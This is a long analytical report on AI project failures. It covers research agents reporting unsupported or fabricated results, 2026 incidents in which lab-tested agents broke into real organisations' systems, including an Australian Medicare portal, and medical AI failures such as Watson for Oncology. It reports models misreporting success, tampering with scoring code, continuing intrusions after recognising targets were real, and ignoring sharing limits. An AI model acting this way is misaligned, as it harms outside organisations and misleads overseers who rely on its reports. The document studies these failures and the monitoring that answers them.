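The many matches also explain why it is useless to check only that a number exists in the files. An agent's result files can contain thousands of numbers. Suppose there are 2,000 of them, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a paper reports a made-up result to three decimal places. The chance that the result matches at least one number in the files is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

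A simple search for a number in the files is even more likely to accept a misattributed number, because that number is in the files by definition. In the hand-checked samples, this search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

An auditor checking a number in a paper has to find out which run produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around the number with the labels on the matching results. It also tries nearby false values, and certifies the number only if the real value fits better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct.

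But the program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the uncertified ones were also correct. An uncertified number therefore needs a human check and should not be assumed false. Given the same evidence as the human checkers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

The papers Claude Opus 5.5 wrote show how an agent can look better than it is. The judge examined only two or three questions about where the numbers in each paper came from, and the agent did well on them. But the program could certify only 14% of the agent's numbers, compared with 76% of GPT-6 Astra's. One possible explanation is that its headline numbers are right but many of the others have no clear source. The researchers have not yet checked enough of its numbers by hand to confirm this.

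An agent may also report success without leaving any evidence of it. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent claimed to have completed eight tasks, none of which could be verified from its records. The experiment comes from *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025), which proposes two safeguards. The agent must state before it starts which files and measurements would prove success, and a program checks for them afterwards. With both in place, no unverified claim got through. However, eight tasks is a very small sample, and a missing record does not prove that the agent did nothing. The program can confirm that an experiment ran and produced the promised files, but not that the experiment was sensible.

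### Good engineering, rejected papers

Good research takes more than accurate reporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the "personas" that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of LLM use and computers for its experiments for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

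They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering. It had read the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and run hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and ended up with narrow negative findings. For one paper it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It used less than half of its LLM budget on both. *InnovatorBench* found similar impatience and poor use of resources in agents that ran on older models, including Claude 4 and GPT-5.

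Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented its results. Subagents, the helper programs it started, reported false results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 papers. The findings probably differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while the integrity check also fails a paper that describes nine runs as ten. The instruction to double-check may also have helped.

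Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced nearly all the same failures, and they plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra has not been tested on these two questions, but its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* also did not meet the scientists' conditions.

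### AI reviewers of AI papers

The agent in the Kirgis experiments could send its drafts to a subagent that acted as a referee and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. In both experiments, the agent gave this review too much weight and cited it in its final report.

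The agent also made poor use of the negative reviews. They contained many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed in with many minor ones. The agent responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it needed to start again with better data.

These experiments cannot show whether AI reviewers recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a tool that rejected everything would have been right both times. Most AI reviewing tools read only the finished manuscript, as did the LLM auditor that did no better than chance. Luo and colleagues cite a report that some human researchers hide messages in their papers to get better marks from AI reviewers. Research agents might learn to do the same.

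*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review. Human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims in some of the accepted papers. The study used older agents than the best ones available now.

Acceptance by human reviewers is stronger evidence, but not by much. One of three papers that The AI Scientist v2 submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the conference ACL accepted a paper by Zochi. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance (an invented figure), a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance:

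1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.88

### Results that a program can check

Agents have done much better on problems where a program can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples from 2026. Agents beat a human baseline at finding faster ways to train a small language model, and others did better than human researchers at using weaker models to train a stronger one. A program measured both results, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own claims of success.

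Mathematics allows the strictest checks. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, verifies every step of a formal proof by fixed rules. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of built-in verification, because the proof assistant determines whether a proof is valid without relying on an LLM's judgment. The reader does not need the agent's logs, because the proof itself contains everything the program has to check.

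Formal proof checking also makes it harmless to report only the best of many attempts. If an agent writes 10,000 proofs and the proof checker Lean accepts one, that proof is valid regardless of the 9,999 failures. By contrast, if an agent tries 50 models on a small test set and reports only the highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system in which an agent searches for an open problem whose best known answer is an object or number that a program can check exactly. One example would be packing circles more tightly into a square, because a program can measure whether any circles overlap. A fresh agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid answers that the checking program would accept. The system starts looking for a better answer only after these checks.

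Searching for invalid answers is necessary because a checking program can miss some. Some agents have raised their scores by tampering with the scoring code. It is much harder to get an invalid proof past a proof assistant, but a proof assistant checks only the formal statement it is given. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended question and that the result is new and worthwhile.

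Few questions in medicine or biology have an answer that a program can check in this way. For example, no program can confirm from a paper and its code that a drug helps patients. Laboratory robots can at least test an agent's ideas in physical experiments, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. After the A-Lab's robots made their powders, chemists spent two years arguing about what the powders were.

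## What failed when AI laboratories tested their own agents in 2026?

In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing entered the computers of real organisations several times. A faulty paper by a research agent misleads its readers, but an agent with internet access can also affect people who have never heard of the experiment.

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release. In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model has to break into a mock computer network. The testers switch off some of the safeguards that the public version has, to see what the model can do without them. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

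### Anthropic's open connection

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs where a Claude model could have reached the internet, the model entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, one of them four times. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

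The tests had used an environment run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. Neither company knew this until July. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

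The earliest incidents dated from April, so discovery took 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic then stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, had identified all three cases by the next day, and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

One reason for the long delay appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A sample is a poor way to find something so rare. If a company reviews a random share s of the runs, the chance that its sample includes at least one of the six is

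1 − (1 − s)⁶

With a 1% sample (an invented figure), the chance is about 6%. For a 95% chance, the company would need to review about 39% of all runs, and the reviewer would still have to recognise what had happened.

Missing validation is a well-supported explanation, since nobody had confirmed that the environment was sealed. Weak supervision explains why the mistake lasted for months. Overtrust fits less well, because the staff relied on a contractor and a network setting rather than on an AI's output.

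### The environment or the model?

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic disputes this, saying that the path out was open and that no model deliberately tried to escape. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend).

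A month later, the company revised its explanation, citing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep treating it as a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The transcripts support this revision. In all four runs, Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the attack continued. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned early on that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were three different tests, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

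On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this case is harder to blame on a misunderstanding about the network.

Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks and earns rewards for good scores, so it can learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. The company had frozen changes to its RL tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheats. Human reviewers had also trusted the company's automated warnings too little. Anthropic found that they sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

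To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that could be won by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked the systems of imaginary outside companies to get a better score. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Cheating in training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment does not show that it caused the behaviour in the real incidents.

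### OpenAI's monitoring gap

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations, which suited shorter tasks, did not reveal the failures that appeared when a limited group of staff used the model. Once, the model published its results on a public site although it had been told to share them only within the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

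OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the rest to be low-severity. Validation had failed, but supervision largely worked because staff were watching a limited trial and stopped it.

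Supervision did not work in time to help Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had focused its monitoring on staff use of its newest models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face, so staff would have had over a day to stop them.

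A replay overstates how well a system works if its developers built it with the incident in mind, just as a test on old records can overstate how well a medical model works. A real case in September is better evidence. When a model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But we can't tell from one success how many incidents the system misses or how many false alarms it raises.

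The Hugging Face case therefore points to weak supervision as a cause of the failure. It also suggests missing validation, because OpenAI relied on a barrier that failed. It is unclear, however, whether more testing beforehand would have found the weakness. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that people accepted a wrong output.

During a cybersecurity test in May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. The report describes this as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. The Google case cannot be attributed to overtrust, missing validation or weak supervision without an account of who had checked the test environment and who was watching the test.

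### 83 days before Australia was told

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending as part of an evaluation. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

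Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament on 23 November provide the remaining details. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, which puts the breach early on 19 June.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
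| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office being told | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

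OpenAI found the breach only through a review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. This is evidence of weak supervision, because nobody stopped the agent and weeks passed before anyone noticed what it had done. It is unclear whether validation was missing. The agent was supposed to look things up online, but the published accounts do not establish whether OpenAI had tested how it would behave when a website refused it information. The accounts contain no evidence of overtrust.

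OpenAI emailed the victim 29 days after recording the breach. This delay does not fit any of the three causes, because the company already knew about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had contacted technical staff at the agency. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

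Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's activity on three other government sites as apparently normal. That description is doubtful for one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because the later documents show that the agent tried and failed to get non-public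 data there before it turned to Medicare. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the RL. It now requires outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor runs live. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The prompts in the April tests had instead stated, falsely, that the model had no internet access.

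Anthropic also disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its post dates this effort mainly to the spring, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as one of the changes after the incidents. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incidents. METR had already reviewed OpenAI's incidents.

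OpenAI stopped running its newest models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work in stages. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Under its new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

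In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of unexpected model behaviour under a new framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first batch on 16 September. An Australian official's email summarised the deadlines as six business days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. If the 12-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed the agency. The breach became public when Albanese announced it on 24 September.

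OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers document their safety measures before they continue any RL run on their most advanced models. A safety case, which is also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. Such cases are not yet OpenAI's standard, and the company calls them an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents did and automatic pauses when a monitor detects a serious problem, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only RL training, but OpenAI's long-running model had caused trouble while staff were using it.

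OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal use of them with tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

In October, OpenAI was still searching for older incidents in tests dating back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI seems to have become faster at notifying those affected. When it discovered another breach of a New South Wales government system around the start of October, it alerted the state within 48 hours, according to Kwon.

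These commitments are mostly voluntary, and much of the evidence that they work comes from the companies themselves. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a law.

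## Are these three causes really what makes projects fail?

OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach fits none of the three causes. Other failures are harder to judge, because a project can lack testing or supervision and still fail for a different reason.

Gaps in testing are so common that almost any failed AI product will have one. In the audit of 1,357 AI medical devices, 97.5% had no registered prospective trial linked to them. If trials had no effect on failure, about 97.5% of failed devices would still lack one. The lack of a trial therefore tells an investigator little about why a device failed. Researchers also have to look at devices that did not fail, as Lee and colleagues did in their study of recalls.

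### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with written or simulated cases | Wrong advice causes doctors to make more errors | How often this happens with real patients | The Pakistani trial of doctors trained in AI |
| External validation | How accurate a model is at another hospital | Whether its errors harmed anyone | The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model |
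| Audit of many products | How common a gap in testing is | Whether the gap caused any failures | The search for trials of 1,357 devices |
| Incident report | A certain kind of failure may be possible | How often it happens, and often whether the AI caused it | The reports about TruDi |
| Post-mortem | What happened in one project | Whether other projects with the same faults succeeded | The University of Texas audit of a cancer project with IBM |

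The trials give the best evidence that overtrust causes errors, although critics dispute whether the same advice from a person would do less harm. But the trials measured wrong answers, and none tracked whether a wrong answer led to a patient being injured. Post-mortems start from a real failure, but the people writing them already know how the project ended, which can make its faults look more decisive than they were.

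### Predicting cost instead of need

Some AI tools fail because their developers chose the wrong thing to predict. One commercial algorithm helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with similar health. *The long road ahead* (Reddy and Shaikh, 2024) attributes this to using healthcare costs as a substitute for health needs. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (Abd-Alrazaq, Solaiman and colleagues, 2025) explains that Black patients' costs were lower partly because they faced barriers to getting care.

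A simple model shows how this happens:

cost = care needed × share of that care received

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Patients in one group receive all the care they need, and patients in another receive 80% of it. A patient in the first group qualifies if they need $10,000 worth of care. A patient in the second must need $12,500 worth, because 80% of $12,500 is $10,000. Even if the algorithm predicts costs perfectly, the second patient must need 25% more care to get the same help.

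External validation would not reveal this fault if the testers also used cost as the outcome, even if they tested the algorithm at every hospital in the country. Human review might not help either, because a doctor who checked only the selected patients would not see those the algorithm had left out. Testing the scores against patients' health would expose the problem, but someone would first have to question the use of cost as the target.

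The definition of the target also affected the results for Epic's sepsis model. In *Why Health AI Implementations Fail*, Singh compares two AUROCs calculated on the same Michigan data, 0.63 from his team and 0.88 from the vendor. A move to a new hospital cannot explain that gap. Different definitions of a correct prediction probably explain much of it, since the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 when predictions made up to three hours after the onset of sepsis also counted.

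Even a correctly defined target may not help anyone decide what to do. Singh distinguishes a patient's risk of returning to hospital from the chance that extra help would prevent the return. A hospital that gives extra help to the patients at highest risk may use much of it on people whose return it cannot prevent.

Developers often have to choose a target from whatever data they have. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about how they make this choice. It describes the work as improvised and short of resources, and notes that existing tools and training assume careful top-down planning. Fifteen interviews cannot show how often developers choose badly, but they suggest why developers can end up using a convenient measure, such as cost, as a proxy for need.

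### When the tool doesn't fit the work

A model can predict the right thing and still be useless in practice. Singh lists several reasons, including a treatment that doesn't work, the wrong users, extra workload and a lack of staff or money. In his example, nurses currently screen every hospital patient for fall risk. A model that predicted falls could save them time, but only if the hospital was willing to stop screening low-risk patients. Otherwise the nurses would do all their old work and also have to deal with the model.

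Staff may also develop the opposite problem to overtrust and start ignoring a tool that interrupts them too often. Ahmed and colleagues describe how excessive or redundant warnings make medical staff less responsive to the critical ones. Their paper synthesizes other research and gives no figure for how often this happens.

Poor data can make a model inaccurate before anyone trusts it. Reddy and Shaikh cite a study by Daneshjou and colleagues, who tested three AI models for skin disease on a varied set of images. The test exposed a weakness: the models did worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases because their training data had lacked diversity.

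Most of these rival causes, such as a bad target or unrepresentative data, create a fault. Missing validation, overtrust and weak supervision let the fault go unnoticed, so both kinds of cause can contribute to the same failure.

### RAND's interviews and the 80% claim

People who build AI systems give a different list of causes. In *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), the US research institute RAND reports interviewing 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and universities, all with at least five years' experience building AI or machine learning models.

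The researchers identified five root causes. Two are that organisations misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want to solve, and that they lack the data to train a model. Asia Financial's *Study suggests ways to overcome high failure rate in AI projects* gives the other three as an interest in new technology for its own sake, weak infrastructure, and problems that are too hard for AI. IP Carrier (2024) quotes an example of a misunderstood problem, in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price when they really want the price with the best profit margin.

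Overtrust is not among the five. This may be because the interviewees build models and see many projects that never reach a user who could overtrust them. They may also find it easier to blame managers than themselves. Clinicians and patients would probably have described different failures. Interviews about failure also cannot show whether successful projects had the same problems.

The university interviews covered prestige and publication incentives, which could also encourage unchecked scientific claims that later turn out to be false. RAND's emphasis on misunderstood problems has some support from direct observation, though at a fashion company rather than in a high-risk setting. Karunakaran and two colleagues spent four years with the company's software developers. They traced disappointing projects to early dealings between developers and other staff, according to Stanford HAI's *Why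 Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*.

RAND's study is also the usual source for the claim that 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND attributes the figure, "more than 80 percent", to "some estimates". It adds that this is twice the rate for IT projects without AI. RAND's own study could not have produced such a rate, because RAND interviewed 65 people about why projects fail and did not count failures in a sample of projects. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly describes the figure as research that RAND cited, but Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* wrongly attributes it to RAND's own research.

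The 80% figure usually appears without a definition of failure or the number of projects counted, so it should not be used as a failure rate for AI in hospitals or laboratories. The definition matters because stopping a project can be the right decision. A Danish hospital compared advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology with its own doctors' advice, found about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the system. A count of failed projects might include this one, even though the test gave the hospital good reason not to buy.

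### Watson for Oncology and MD Anderson

IBM's Watson, the computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was the basis for two cancer projects. The MD Anderson Cancer Center worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never went into clinical use. IBM also developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and sold it to hospitals around the world. Different things went wrong in the two projects, though people often treat them as one failure.

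In 2012, MD Anderson approved a small investment, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. It eventually spent $62.1 million and skirted the University of Texas's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). Ars Technica reports that the university's auditors found most of the agreements had not gone through competitive bidding, and some fees were just below the amount that would have required the Board of Regents' approval. The auditors also found that MD Anderson paid invoices whether or not it had received the services, and that it spent donations before they arrived, which left the project $11.59 million in deficit.

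The project also had a technical problem. MD Anderson's new medical records software was incompatible with Watson, and nobody made the necessary updates, so Watson could not receive new information. Lynda Chin, who led the project, had not put it through the IT department's approval process because she considered it research. The auditors thought the department should have overseen it. Chin disputed this and questioned their objectivity.

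The software may have worked reasonably well. Staff told the auditors that it was nearly 90% accurate in internal tests on lung cancer. *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records* reports a recall of 0.999 and a precision of 0.88 for its lung cancer treatment options, so it found nearly all the appropriate options, and 88% of those it suggested were appropriate. The audit gave no opinion on Watson's abilities, according to Engadget's *Watson cancer research runs into trouble* (2017). *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* notes that nobody had piloted the system outside MD Anderson by the time IBM ended its support in September 2016.

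Overtrust in the system's medical advice therefore cannot explain the MD Anderson failure. Management was poor, but weak supervision here means failing to catch wrong output, and there is no sign that wrong output ended the project. Missing validation doesn't explain the failure well either, because a trial with patients would have required a working connection to the records, which the project lacked.

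Watson for Oncology did reach patients. The medical news site STAT published an investigation of it in 2017, which Scientific American carried as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what Watson should recommend for patients with particular characteristics. In a bladder cancer session that the reporters watched, doctors had to classify treatments as recommended, alternative or not recommended, even where there was little evidence. The training reflected the doctors' preferences and did not use patients' survival to determine which treatments were best. This choice of training target was a problem, at least for anyone who expected Watson to discover better treatments.

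A year later, STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The slides attributed these largely to Watson's training on a small number of "synthetic", or invented, cancer cases, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes a recommendation to give a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. IBM disputed STAT's report and said no patients had been harmed, according to Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018). The earlier investigation had described plans to use real patients' cases in later training sessions on bladder cancer, so Watson was probably not trained only on invented cases.

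IBM had not run a clinical trial of Watson for Oncology by the time of the 2017 investigation. Studies of the product had appeared only as conference abstracts, and all but one came from paying customers, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, disagreed that the company should have run a trial before selling it, arguing that nobody has done a randomised trial of parachutes either. But a parachute's benefit is obvious, whereas oncologists who disagreed with Watson could not know whose choice would help the patient more.

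Most of the studies measured only how often Watson agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found agreement rates from 23.2% to 95.83% across 26 studies. Agreement was generally lower for advanced cancer, older patients and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. South Korea's national insurance, for example, did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. High agreement would not prove that Watson improved care, because a system that always matched the doctors would not change any treatment.

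Commercial pressure helps explain why the tests were missing. IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 straight quarters, and STAT concluded from its interviews that the company had rushed the product out. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, pointed out that IBM could sell Watson in his country and the United States without a trial, and that a disappointing result would have hurt the company. IBM said it had worked with researchers and presented data on Watson.

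According to Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues, Watson for Oncology was withdrawn from the market because its recommendations, learned mainly from synthetic data from one cancer centre, did not suit other hospitals. Missing validation is a good explanation for how such a product reached more than 50 hospitals, but not for why some doctors found even correct advice useless. Specialists at a Thai hospital saw little point in adding their own guidelines to Watson and then having it repeat them.

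### Quiet failures and missing denominators

A dangerous recommendation attracts more attention than a tool that staff gradually stop using. In an invented example, 100 deployments harm someone and 300 end quietly because nobody finds them useful. If journalists report half the harmful cases but only 2% of the quiet ones, the public hears about 50 harmful failures and 6 quiet ones. Harmful cases make up 25% of all failures but 89% of the reported ones.

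Incident collections and RAND's interviews suggest such different causes possibly because they capture failures at different stages. Overtrust and weak supervision matter most after people start using a tool, while bad data and misunderstood problems can end a project long before that. Studying only harmful incidents will therefore exaggerate the role of overtrust and weak supervision, which may be underestimated if researchers interview only developers.

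Successful deployments are also easy to miss. Singh cites what he calls the AI paradox in health, that the tools researchers study aren't the ones hospitals implement. Without studies of ordinary use, nobody can say how many hospitals had the same gaps in testing or supervision but no serious problem.

Most incident reports also lack a denominator. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has an entry on Watson based on two news reports, including STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Nextgov reported that Watson's oncology system had helped care for more than 84,000 patients, but "multiple examples" of unsafe advice could mean five or 500, so we can't calculate a meaningful rate. Anthropic, unusually, reported both numbers: six intrusions in 141,006 test runs.

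Even a known AI error rate needs a comparison with what people did before:

change in errors = error rate with AI − error rate without AI

A list of AI errors cannot establish whether AI made care worse unless it is compared with doctors' own errors. In the University of California, Davis, pilot, about 5% of AI-written notes contained significant errors. If 8% of doctors' own notes had significant errors, the AI scribe would prevent 30 faulty notes in every 1,000. If the doctors' rate was 2%, it would add 30. Both rates for doctors are invented for illustration.

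The Danish hospital's 33% agreement with Watson needs a similar comparison. Oncologists often disagree about the same patient, especially when the first treatment has failed. The 33% would look very low if doctors at two good hospitals agreed on 85% of these cases, but much less surprising if they agreed on 40%.

The human error rate also matters for judging overtrust. Doctors at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time. This may have been overtrust, but it could still have improved care, because the alternative was treatment by generalists with little or no cancer training. Without data on patient outcomes, nobody can tell whether it did.

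### Which failures the three causes explain

The three causes best explain a failure when a specific check would have caught the fault in time. Missing validation explains Anthropic's open internet connection and the spread of Epic's first sepsis model. Weak supervision explains why OpenAI did not stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The best evidence for overtrust still comes from experiments.

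The three causes only partly explain the care-management algorithm's failure. Better validation could have exposed the bias, but the developers created it by choosing cost as the target. The causes also only partly explain Watson for Oncology's failure, since commercial pressure is a likely reason for the missing trials. At MD Anderson, the three problems were present, but they only accompanied the project's trouble with its contracts and records software.

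Widening the definitions of the three causes could make them fit every case, but they would then be of little use for choosing a remedy. "Weak supervision" could include poor control of invoices, and "missing validation" could include any question that nobody asked. The remedies for these problems differ. For example, a warning about automation bias would not have connected Watson to MD Anderson's records.

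## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Few safeguards are supported by evidence from real patients. The best evidence comes from large randomised trials of AI tools in which a clinician stayed in charge. These trials tested the tool and its safeguards together, so they cannot separate the effect of a safeguard from that of the tool. Researchers have tested individual safeguards, but mostly on written cases or past records, or in studies run entirely on computers.

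### Breast screening in Sweden

A health service can test a tool by introducing it for a random half of its patients and comparing the two halves. The largest trial of this kind is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial in which AI-supported screening found more cancers with less reading work for radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, so at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

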